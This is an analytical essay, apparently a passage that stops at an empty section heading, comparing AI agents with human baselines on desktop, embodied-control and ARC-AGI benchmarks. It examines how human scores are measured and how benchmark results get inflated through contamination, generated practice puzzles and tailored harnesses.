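OSWorld, published by Xie and colleagues in 2024, tests agents on 369 tasks in real desktop programs, such as changing a browser setting or correcting a spreadsheet. A script checks the result of each task. At launch, people completed 72.36 per cent of the tasks, typically in about two minutes each, while the best model completed 12.24 per cent.

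By the summer of 2026, several developers were reporting scores between 78.7 and 86.1 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) then compared agents under uniform conditions on 50 tasks chosen to represent the full set. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6 per cent at its highest tested effort, averaging 127 seconds per task, and 90.8 per cent at low effort, averaging about 90 seconds. Google's much cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored 91.6 per cent.

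The comparison with people isn't exact, because the human score comes from the original 369 tasks, and repairs to faulty tasks would probably have raised it. Aggarwal and colleagues also gave partial credit for incomplete work. Even so, the agents' 19-point lead makes it hard to argue that people are still better at short desktop tasks. The best agents are also at least as fast as people, though some others are slower. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came within two points of Astra's best score but took more than seven minutes per task.

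Aggarwal and colleagues also found that taking screenshots sooner after each action made Astra slower. An agent normally waits two or three seconds after an action before receiving the next screenshot, which gives the program time to respond. When they cut this delay to a few hundredths of a second or less, Astra's average task time at low effort rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. In one case, Astra chose "Save As", received a screenshot taken before the dialog box had opened, and didn't see the box until it requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later.

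A person who saw only that first picture would be puzzled too. People avoid the problem because they see the screen continuously, so this is a weakness of the interface. But a person would probably soon learn to wait a moment before asking for the picture, and Astra did not use such short waits well.

### Office work that takes hours

The OSWorld team responded to the high scores with a much harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and involve ordinary office programs, specialist software, and 31 imitation websites for services such as email and banking.

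In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, finds the receipts and the matching bank charges, and looks up the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may change the task halfway through. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, who is simulated by another language model.

Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints. Full-completion scoring gives the agent credit only if it gets everything right, while partial scoring gives it credit for the checkpoints it meets. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in the original paper, fully completing 20.6 per cent of tasks and averaging a partial score of 54.8 per cent. It had scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified.

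Full-completion scoring counts a task only if the agent meets every checkpoint, so a small chance of error at each one can greatly lower the score. If an agent had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 27 independent checkpoints, it would complete the task only 25 per cent of the time. To complete the task half the time, it would need about a 97.5 per cent chance at each checkpoint. Real checkpoints aren't independent, but the calculation helps to explain why an agent can meet most checkpoints and still finish few tasks.

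OpenAI has reported a score of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. It would be wrong to set this beside Opus 4.8's 20.6 per cent and conclude that agents more than tripled their success rate within months, because Astra's score includes partial credit. If an agent completes a share c of the tasks and earns an average score q on the rest, its partial score is

P = c + (1 − c) × q

For Opus 4.8, q (the average score on unfinished tasks) is about 0.43. If Astra's q were also 0.43, its partial score of 72.6 per cent would mean that it fully completed 52 per cent of the tasks. If its q were 0.65, it would have completed only 22 per cent. We can't tell from the partial score alone which figure is closer to the truth.

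Comparing partial scores with each other is better, but the test conditions still differ. *RSIAgent* (2026) notes that published systems used their own harnesses and limits on running time, so their scores don't come from matched tests. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that could type system commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard. The model that played the user and judged some of the answers also differed from the one in the original tests.

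The best like-for-like figures come from Aggarwal and colleagues, who ran current agents on 52 of the tasks with partial credit:

| Agent and reasoning effort | Partial score | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 76.9% | 21 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 60.2% | 51 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 52.1% | 23 minutes |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 28.5% | 80 minutes |

Kimi K3 was almost level with Astra on the short OSWorld tasks but far behind it here, so a model's success on short tasks is a poor guide to its success on long ones. Astra's time per task suggests that slowness isn't the main obstacle in ordinary office work.

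OSWorld 2.0 doesn't establish that ordinary people would do better than agents. Two annotators completed and timed each task, which shows that the tasks are possible, but the human figures are completion times for a skilled user, not pass rates for a sample of the public. Some tasks require video editing or rebuilding a metal bracket in engineering software, which few people could do without training.

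The paper counts a task as easy for people if a skilled person needs less than half an hour, and as easy for agents if five models earned an average partial score above 0.7. Only 11.1 per cent of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. The paper's rounded percentages are consistent with a group of nine such tasks, one of which was easy for agents. That is too few to support a general claim, but the individual failures are informative.

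### Why agents fail at office work

In one of the simplest failures, an agent tries to close a moving pop-up advertisement on a travel website. It sees the close button in a screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks. A person who saw only occasional photographs of the screen and whose clicks arrived several seconds late would fail too. *OSWorld 2.0* reasonably treats this as a failure of timing, since the agent understands what the button is for.

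Action video games consist largely of moments when the player must act quickly. A poor score would therefore be weak evidence about an agent's reasoning unless the game paused while the agent was thinking, as the games in ARC-AGI-3 do.

Other failures are better evidence of a weakness in reasoning, or at least in keeping track of the task, because timing doesn't explain them. In a purchasing task, new chat messages changed the budget and the choice of suppliers, but agents kept following the old instructions. In a visa task, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications instead of asking the user for the missing financial documents. A person who had only the agent's screenshots could still read the messages and ask for the documents.

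Memory is harder to judge. In the expense task, agents found the right details but had lost some of them by the time they filled in the form. A person who couldn't take notes would probably also forget an exact amount after several hundred steps, but would know it was missing and open the receipt again. All the agents examined spent less than 7 per cent of their activity on recovering from and repairing errors. Better notes might help, but an agent also has to notice when something needs checking.

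Tasks that require visual precision do not seem to be especially hard for GPT-5.5. Its average partial score on them was 51.2 per cent, slightly above its 49.5 per cent on the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9 per cent on the visual tasks, lower than on the rest.

The paper's analysis covers models from before the summer of 2026. Astra's higher partial scores suggest that it makes fewer such mistakes, but don't show which ones it no longer makes.

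### A laboratory built for animals

Knowing software helps with tasks on a screen, and language models can learn about software from text. Skeptics may prefer tests of what animals and small children learn by moving around. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024), language models controlled a body in Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory based on experiments with animals. Other researchers had already put language models into video games such as StarCraft II and Minecraft, but the physics in such games is often very simplified.

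In Animal-AI, the player is a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as the ball. The player earns points by touching green and yellow balls and loses them by touching red balls or red zones. The score also falls with time. The tasks come in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the player only has to reach a reward. Later levels add walls and ramps, rewards that roll out of sight, and objects that the player has to use as tools.

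Mecattaf and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 tasks, four from each level, that 59 children aged six to ten had already completed in another study. Each model had three attempts at each task, or 12 per level. The models received a description of the game and controlled the ball with written commands such as "Turn(90)" and "Go(10)".

The models passed some tasks in the first two levels and very few after that. The children did better at every level, but in levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, roughly a quarter or more of them did no better than a model, and the models' scores were very low. Those levels don't fit well the requirement that people pass and models fail, because it isn't clear that most children would pass them.

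Showing the models an example of successful play made no clear difference overall. The children had watched a two-minute video of the game, and the models might have done badly because they hadn't seen it played. So in a second experiment, the researchers gave the models pictures and commands from a successful game and repeated only the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, while Gemini became worse on both.

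The interface put the models at a serious disadvantage. The children saw the arena continuously and could correct every movement, while a model saw only one picture after each set of commands. If it turned halfway round, it could miss a reward to its side, and in tasks where a reward rolls behind a wall, it might never have seen the reward move. A model could also send only 30 sets of commands per task and, unlike the children, couldn't learn from one task to the next.

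Steering blind is hard even for a player who understands the task perfectly. The ball turns in steps of six degrees, so the best available direction can be off by up to three degrees. Over a distance of 20 units, that is an error of

20 × sin 3° ≈ 1.05 units

or slightly more than the width of the ball. This is enough to miss a small reward. A child would see the error developing and correct it, but a model found out only after it had stopped.

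Children who had to play with written commands and occasional photographs would probably have failed many of the tasks too. The study therefore shows that models from 2024 controlled a body badly through this interface, but it is weak evidence that they didn't understand walls, ramps or hidden objects. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty steering may have hidden the abilities they wanted to measure. They suggest letting the models act frame by frame, or training them in simple navigation first.

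### Robots that a language model controls

Two years later, a general-purpose model could control real robots without any special training for them. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra on eight robots, including single arms, two-armed robots and a humanoid. Astra received pictures from the robot's cameras and a written description of the machine, and a person judged whether it had succeeded. The results depended much more on the task than on the robot:

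| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up rigid objects and putting them down | 17 of 18 |
| Turning, walking and stopping with a humanoid | 3 of 3 |
| Picking up and dropping an object with a humanoid | 2 of 3 |
| Folding cloth with one of the single arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

Most adults can push a plug into a socket, but eleven failures are only weak evidence that the agent can't. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 24 per cent, or higher if trials on the same robot aren't independent.

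The comparison is also unfair to the agent, because a person feels the plug touch the socket and adjusts the pressure without thinking, while Astra had no direct feedback on the load its commands put on the robot. On one arm, two of the three attempts to insert the plug ended in a collision fault that Astra couldn't clear. A person who controlled the same arm by typing positions, without a sense of touch, might well fail too.

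Astra's success at putting a flower in a vase depended on whether a camera showed the mouth of the vase. On a single-armed robot, the wrist camera couldn't show it, and Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra worked out that it could move the free arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth, and then put the flower in.

Astra's success also depended on the form of its commands. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, it succeeded in 18.1 per cent of attempts when it gave directions and distances, 15.6 per cent when it specified where the robot's hand should go, and 9.7 per cent when it had to set the angles of the joints. People would also find it hard to pick up a cup if they had to state the angle of each joint in their arm.

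Scores in simulation can be much higher. When Astra could first study recorded demonstrations and then take up to ten times the usual number of steps, it reached 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo and more than 95 per cent on some other benchmarks. The extra steps helped because Astra often detected a mistake and tried again.

Astra also misjudged what it saw. In one task, the handle of a mug overlapped with a peg in the camera picture, and Astra concluded that the mug was hanging there without checking whether the peg went through the handle. The mug ended up on the table. A person who saw only the same flat picture could also be fooled, but would probably look from another angle or gently tug the mug.

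All these simulators pause while Astra thinks. The usual step limits on RoboDojo allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, but Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computing. On the real humanoid, it spent about 90 per cent of the time thinking, and a single attempt to pick something up took more than an hour. Extra attempts also wear out real robots and can overheat them.

People therefore have a clear advantage in speed in the physical world. A person who needed an hour to move one object would be of little use in a kitchen, however good their plan. But slowness alone isn't a failure of reasoning, because an agent that can pick up the object after an hour has worked out how to do it.

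### A kitchen that doesn't wait

The same researchers built a simulated flat in which time continues while the agent thinks. Astra controlled a two-armed robot there, without demonstrations, and received requests such as making breakfast. The paper describes five failures, which aren't enough to give a failure rate but help distinguish problems with speed from other problems.

In one, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, then carried fruit to the table and left the door open for almost eight minutes. Its cameras may not have shown the door during that time, but a person would normally remember to close it without seeing it again. This looks more like a failure to keep track of its own actions than a problem with vision.

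In another, Astra held the refrigerator door open with one arm, but the door blocked the other arm from reaching the bacon. When it let go of the handle to reach inside, the door swung shut. Astra needed to move the robot to a better position. A person steering the robot through its cameras would probably realize this after a failed attempt or two, although the width of an unfamiliar body is hard to judge at first.

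Astra also kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap that it needed to turn, while the sink overflowed. A slow person might have let the sink overflow too, but slowness doesn't explain why Astra kept repeating a movement that didn't work. Trying another movement requires neither speed nor good eyesight. Earlier models failed in a similar way on ARC-AGI-3. Astra has nearly mastered that test but still failed with the tap, so an ability shown in one setting may be unreliable in another.

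Astra used a robot's camera to watch an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But the burner stayed on while Astra was deciding and acting. It went off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg was charred.

Astra planned as if the egg would stop cooking while it decided what to do. A faster model might have saved the egg, but a person who knew that they reacted slowly could have turned the burner down or started to switch it off early, as cooks do with a hotplate that stays hot for a while. To find out how much of the problem was speed, a tester could tell the agent in advance how long its decisions take and see whether it then allows for the delay.

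## Who are the typical humans, and how are they measured?

Published results usually give the name of an agent's model and a date, but they often label the score for people only as "human". That score may be the average of everyone who tried, the result of a few good solvers, or the share of tasks that at least one person solved, so an agent can score above one of these and far below another.

Researchers have measured human performance on the ARC-AGI puzzles in all three ways. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human score for the private puzzles of the first version came from only two people, who got 97 and 98 per cent. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the public puzzles by other researchers, reports both the average score and the share of tasks that at least one participant solved. Some participants dropped out before seeing all their puzzles, so the researchers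 simulated the missing scores and gave a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of the average.

### Who took the tests

ARC Prize ran much larger studies for the next two versions. Chollet and colleagues describe the one for ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* places in San Diego, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the other:

| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 407 | 486 |
| Place | Conference room in San Diego | Testing centre in San Francisco |
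| Session | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Pay | $115–150, plus $5 per task solved | $115–140, plus $5 per game solved |
| Preparation | Survey and a tutorial on the interface | No instructions for the games |
| Tries | The first two at each task counted | One per game, but players could restart a level |
| What counts as an attempt | Looking at a task for more than 5 seconds | More than 30 actions in less than 30 minutes |
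| Condition for keeping a task | At least two people solved at least part of it | At least two people completed every level |

The participants were members of the public with varied jobs, but they all had to be able to spend 90 minutes at a test site in California, and for ARC-AGI-3 on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. This selection may matter less than it seems, because Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance on ARC-AGI-2 and occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. People still differed considerably in speed and accuracy, so the survey did not measure whatever separated the good solvers from the weak ones.

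ARC Prize could have had far more data for ARC-AGI-3 from people who played the preview games online, but it did not use those players for scoring because some might have practised anonymously before logging in. Practised players would make the human baseline too hard to beat.

SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7 per cent is the average score of only nine people. Its makers said in their report, quoted in *Simple Bench Public*, that as a small, self-funded team they couldn't recruit enough volunteers for a statistically robust average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the 95 per cent margin of error for nine people is nearly eight points, so the true average could be anywhere from 76 to 91 per cent.

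### Four averages and a perfect score

ARC Prize gives people a score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but the average participant did much worse. Participants made 13,405 attempts at candidate puzzles, many of which ARC Prize later rejected, and 62 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Chollet and colleagues also give 66 per cent for all attempts and 75 per cent for results grouped by task. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault point out in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* that ARC Prize's website has also given 60 per cent.

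Averages like these can differ even when each is calculated correctly. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try a hard one and four solve it. The success rates for the two puzzles are 100 and 40 per cent, so the average by puzzle is 70 per cent. Six of the twelve attempts succeeded, so the average by attempt is 50 per cent. The "panel" scores 100 per cent because at least two people solved each puzzle.

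The panel scored 100 per cent because ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. Any group, however weak, would get the same score on puzzles chosen because its members had solved them. The score therefore isn't really a measurement, though it does show that the puzzles can be solved.

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault call the published human data deceptive. They argue that even 66 per cent is too high, because participants had a fixed time, earned money for correct answers and lost nothing for wrong ones. A puzzle with a 50 per cent chance of success after ten minutes was worth 25 cents a minute, while an easy one finished in 2.2 minutes, the median for successful solutions, was worth about $2.27 a minute. Participants could therefore earn more by skipping hard puzzles, and a skip within five seconds didn't count as an attempt. They conclude that the fair average lies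 between 0 and 66 per cent.

They are right about the incentive but probably wrong that it can only have inflated the score. Someone who looked at a hard puzzle for ten seconds and moved on was counted as failing it, which lowered the average. Most participants also worked through the tasks in order, as instructed. The same people might have scored above 66 per cent with more time or a stronger reason to persist.

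In the ARC-AGI-3 study, which used the same bonus, a few participants rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones, so the concern about skipping is justified. ARC Prize excluded their sessions and attributed their behaviour to a misunderstanding of the bonus, but they may have understood it and abandoned the difficult games because of it.

### How hard can a game be and still count as solvable?

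The filter for ARC-AGI-3, two full completions among about ten players, can let very hard games through. If a randomly chosen person has a probability p of completing a game, the probability that at least two out of ten do so is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

The second term is the chance that nobody completes it, and the third is the chance that exactly one person does. For p = 0.2 these are 10.7 and 26.8 per cent, so the game passes the filter 62.4 per cent of the time.

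| Chance that one person completes the game | Chance that the game passes the filter |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

A game that only one person in five finishes is therefore more likely than not to count as solvable by humans. The odds are the same whether everyone has a 20 per cent chance of finishing or one person in five always finishes.

Games that failed the filter went back to their developers for revision. With ten new people in the second round, a game with a 20 per cent success rate would have an 86 per cent chance of passing at least one of the two rounds, even if the revisions didn't help.

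Selection also makes the surviving games look easier than they are. Among games with a true success rate of 20 per cent, those that pass the filter average 2.8 completions out of ten, because the filter removes games that by chance had none or one. The survivors therefore appear to have a success rate of 28 per cent.

The filter's main purpose is to remove games that are broken or impossible to understand, and it does this well. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games and ended up with 135. Passing the filter doesn't show that a typical person can complete a game.

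### What the individual players did

Completion rates on the 25 public games, 42 per cent overall, differ greatly from game to game. In the results that ARC Prize published, more than half of the players completed six of the games, exactly half completed four, and fewer than half completed the other fifteen. These five games show how much the results vary:

| Game | Levels | Players who completed all of them | Levels completed by the ten best players |
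|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 of 10 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| ft09 | 6 | 4 of 10 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| lf52 | 10 | 4 of 11 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1 |
| ka59 | 7 | 3 of 10 | 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| bp35 | 9 | 2 of 14 | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 |

The game bp35 has the lowest completion rate of the 25 games. But at least ten of its 14 players completed two thirds of the levels or more, so they had evidently learned how it works. In ka59, half of the players completed one level or none, which looks much more like a failure to work out the game. Counting only full completions would rank ka59 as easier than bp35.

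The figures for single games are also very uncertain. If two out of 14 people complete a game, the true completion rate could be between about 2 and 43 per cent. Even r11l, which everyone completed, could have a true rate as low as 69 per cent.

Some participants probably failed because they lost patience. They could spend 20 minutes on a game before the staff asked them to finish, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. These players may have judged that they could earn five dollars more easily on another game. However, the data exclude anyone who gave up within 30 actions, so the completion rate among everyone who saw a game could be lower than 42 per cent.

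The published table groups results by game, which makes it hard to apply the two-sided requirement. A 50 per cent completion rate could mean that half the population nearly always succeeds, or that everyone succeeds half the time. ARC Prize can't have people repeat a game, because the second attempt would no longer measure learning. But each person tried about nine games in a session, so a tester could calculate each person's completion rate and report how those rates vary.

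The median baseline for efficiency also excludes weaker players, because it counts only people who completed the level. When only two people completed it, the slower one sets the baseline, as under the old second-best rule. This happened on the last level of bp35, where the "median" human ranked second out of 14.

The forum user momom2 calls the launch comparison between people and models "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to produce a striking result. Using the published graphs and help from Claude, momom2 roughly estimated that the average person would score between 40 and 80 per cent under the rules for models. OpenAI's later estimate of 48 per cent is within that range. The accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize stated its rules openly and published the data that critics use against it. But a reader who saw only "100 per cent" would have badly overestimated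 how well ordinary people do.

### Percentiles instead of one number

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault object to any single human score, even an accurate one, because it doesn't show how much people's scores vary. Suppose that people average 60 points on a test and a model gets 72. If people's scores are normally distributed, the model beats about 99 per cent of people when the standard deviation is 5 points, but only about 73 per cent when it is 20 points.

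They would like every benchmark to report how scores are distributed in a representative sample of the population. For a test that needs special knowledge, results for groups such as mathematics undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers would be enough. When that is too expensive, they want results for at least two people or groups at different points in the distribution, with an honest estimate of where those points are. They also want people and models to take the test under comparable conditions.

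AutumnBench, from researchers at MIT, is a set of small grid worlds with hidden rules. PPC Land reports that the researchers recruited English speakers through the online service Prolific, checked their attention and comprehension, and set the human baseline at the 80th percentile of 20 attempts per problem. An agent as good as the median participant would therefore fall below the baseline.

Percentiles aren't a useful way to compare a model with people if the model earns its score differently. IQ tests have long reported percentiles, but Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault reject these tests for models because the tests reward knowledge and speed. They consider it absurd that OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa Norway test, which would put a person ahead of about 99 per cent of the population.

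### Starburst

Their own candidate for a better test is Starburst, a puzzle game that Lenthall-Cleary created in summer 2024 as an intelligence test for people. The player receives astronomical observations from a simple fictional universe and has to work out its laws of physics. Better instruments become available as the game advances through 20 technological eras, so the puzzle gets easier. The score is the era in which the player finds the laws, and a lower score is better.

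Until era 9, the observations are mostly lists of the angles at which objects appeared above the horizon. They leave out some objects and often don't show whether two sightings are of the same object. From era 10, the player has a complete map in which every object has a permanent label. Lenthall-Cleary thinks that in era 16 and later a model could succeed by recognising something it knows from its training data, so he treated a solution in era 15 or earlier as the first sign of real reasoning.

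His essay *Starburst* gives these results up to April 2026:

| Player | Era of solution |
|---|---|
| Ethan, a friend of Lenthall-Cleary | 5 |
| Gaboriault | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 |
| o1 | 16, occasionally |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18 |

In February 2025, Lenthall-Cleary suspected, with low confidence, that the next models would not get past era 16. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got past it less than two months later. The results in the table predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the two human players still lead.

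The models might have failed because the task is long, since the three human trials took 12, 14 and 48 hours. To check this, Lenthall-Cleary made two shorter games of the same kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro mastered the two-hour game, but no model he tested, including Google's more expensive Gemini Deep Think, mastered the four-hour one. Some of these models could complete software tasks that take people much longer than four hours. He reasonably concludes that length isn't the whole explanation.

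Starburst doesn't yet provide the kind of baseline that its makers demand of others. The essay says that era 10 corresponds to a "somewhat smart" person, but it reports no result for such a person. The two human scores it reports come from friends of the designer, who describes them as highly intelligent. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault acknowledge that they have very little data. At the average length of the three trials, testing 100 players would take about 2,470 hours, nearly six times the total playing time in ARC Prize's study for ARC-AGI-3.

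### Should the standard be a capable person?

A defender of ARC Prize can reply that a test of general intelligence doesn't have to use the average person as its standard. *ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. If one untrained person can learn a game in ten minutes, learning it is within human ability, even if nine others gave up. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault grant that the best person is the natural standard when a definition requires a machine to match the best humans at everything, though they would call such a machine superintelligent.

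A standard based on capable people also reduces the influence of boredom and misunderstanding, and keeps a test useful for longer. Chollet and colleagues say that people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution could solve more than 97 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 without much effort. They count this as a limitation because the test can't tell these people apart.

The gap between capable and average people can be large. Gaboriault solved the first 13 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, 12 of them on his first try. Someone with a 66 per cent chance of solving each task would solve all 13 only about once in 220 times. An agent that solves three quarters of such tasks would do better than the average participant but clearly worse than Gaboriault.

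Both standards are legitimate, but they support different claims. If agents fail a test that capable people pass, they haven't matched everything human intelligence can do. A doubter who says agents have no general intelligence at all needs a test that most people pass, because otherwise the same argument would show that most people have none either.

### Did people and models get the same instructions?

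ARC Prize says that neither people nor models had an information advantage on ARC-AGI-3, and it didn't tell either group that they were taking an ARC Prize test. But Lenthall-Cleary claims that the set-ups of SimpleBench and the ARC-AGI tests give people unfair advantages, presumably to make the benchmarks look harder for machines.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, because people and models received the same instructions but played under different conditions. People tried about nine games in a row, so by the last one they had practice at working out games of this type, which a model that starts every game with an empty memory doesn't have. People also had a time limit but no limit on actions, and they could remember their earlier reasoning, which some models on the plain harness could not.

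Other differences favour the models, which don't get tired or bored and aren't asked to finish after 20 minutes. It is hard to say which side benefits more overall, but testers can measure the effect of a single condition. They could, for example, give each person only one game, or let a model play eight practice games first and keep its notes.

ARC Prize (2025) allowed both people and AI two attempts per task on ARC-AGI-2, but the human score of 100 per cent belongs to a panel. A panel of ten people with two attempts each has up to 20 chances at a task. An agent that solved each task in 20 per cent of its runs would score about 20 per cent on the leaderboard. If it had ten independent runs at each task and needed only two successes, as the panel did, its expected score would be 62 per cent.

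### What a human baseline should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, but its recommendations on human baselines would suit other benchmarks too. A report should state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It should describe the test conditions, including any resources participants could use, and list any differences from the AI's test. If the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score, the report should explain why. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

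ARC Prize's documents meet most of these requirements for ARC-AGI-3 and give unusually full details of recruitment, pay and time limits. The launch comparison falls well short of the requirement about measures, because the human and machine scores measured different things. SimpleBench uses an average for both humans and machines, which is easier to interpret, but it tested far fewer people.

AI companies have been less thorough. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against the standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

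## How are these tests gamed, and what protects them?

Comparing a machine with a human baseline makes sense only if the machine needs roughly the same abilities as people to earn its score. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that IQ tests can fail this requirement. Their program, a student project of about 960 lines of code with a list of 25,143 words, scored above the human average of 100 on some of the tests.

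The program recognised a few common types of question. Given a series such as 7, 10, 13, 16, it checked for a constant difference, a constant ratio and a handful of other patterns, such as square numbers. It searched its list to find a prefix or suffix that completes two words. For types it couldn't handle, such as picking the odd one out, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score that guessing would earn on average.

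People who are good at number series tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning too, so we can learn a lot about a person from a few such questions. This program could do nothing except answer them, so its score is almost no evidence of broader ability. Language models can do far more, but their scores can also rise without the ability a test is meant to measure.

### Test material in the training data

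When a test is contaminated, a model's correct answer may come from memory alone. ARC Prize found a sign of contamination when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI puzzles. The model received each puzzle as a grid of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Its reasoning still called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data.

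That data could have been only public puzzles and discussions of them, so the colour names don't show that Gemini had seen any hidden test items. But a model familiar with the format can skip working out what kind of rule to look for, which a newcomer has to do.

### Practice on generated puzzles

A developer can prepare a model for a hidden test without seeing its items. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method in which a model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of puzzles, the model will have practiced on something similar to almost any hidden item, so it will have little left to work out.

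NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, openly did something similar. It generated puzzles to train a model with four billion parameters. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, which employs two of the team's members, the model scored 24.03 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, outperforming far larger and more expensive models. The rules allowed this training, but by Chollet's definition, so much practice makes the score a weaker sign of intelligence.

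It is harder to tell how much such practice raises commercial models' scores. ARC Prize suspects that it accounts for part of their scores on the first two versions of its test. The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained the model on similar games, though the timing doesn't show that it did.

### A harness written for the test

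ARC Prize worries about two ways of tailoring an agent to its games. Task-specific overfitting means building the agent with knowledge of the games it will play. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing the agent for this type of game in general, for example with a harness that contains strategies for exploring them. In both cases, part of the score measures the intelligence of the people who built the agent.

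The usual example is the Duke University harness, with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, tr87, and zero on another, bp35. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the first game as known and the second as unfamiliar. But according to ARC Prize, the researchers built the harness around three other games and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time.

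The harness worked on tr87 and failed on bp35, and its designers had seen neither game. It may have failed on bp35 because that game is harder. Only two of 14 people completed it, while ARC Prize reports that six of 12 completed tr87. ARC Prize also says that scores differed sharply between the games the researchers had and the games they didn't. That difference would be better evidence of overfitting, but these two results don't show it.

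A more informative check is whether a harness also helps on tests it was not designed for. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes an agent write its theory of a game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness runs all the earlier moves through the program and reports every wrong prediction, so that the agent can correct its theory. The agent can then use the program to search for a series of moves that reaches a goal, and it carries them out one at a time until a prediction fails.

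On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent in Claude Code and 99.2 per cent in Schema. Zeng and colleagues also tried Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, it won 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness. On MazeBench, Astra with Schema matched the median of the 50 best human players.

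The gains also seem to come from general features of the harness. On the ten hardest ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 per cent with the full Schema harness. The score fell to 58.8 per cent when the agent had to keep its theory in prose, and to 52.4 per cent when the harness no longer stopped after a wrong prediction. Neither feature contains information about a particular game. But all three benchmarks reward working out hidden rules in a small artificial world, so the results don't show that Schema would help with other problems.

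After OpenAI's results in July, Chollet offered a rule for which harnesses to allow. As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he excludes harnesses that were made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge about its format. He accepts general settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers who repeatedly run an agent on the same benchmark adjust its prompts, time limits and error recovery after each failure. Each adjustment may look like ordinary engineering, but together they can fit the agent to the benchmark.

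### NVIDIA's perfect score

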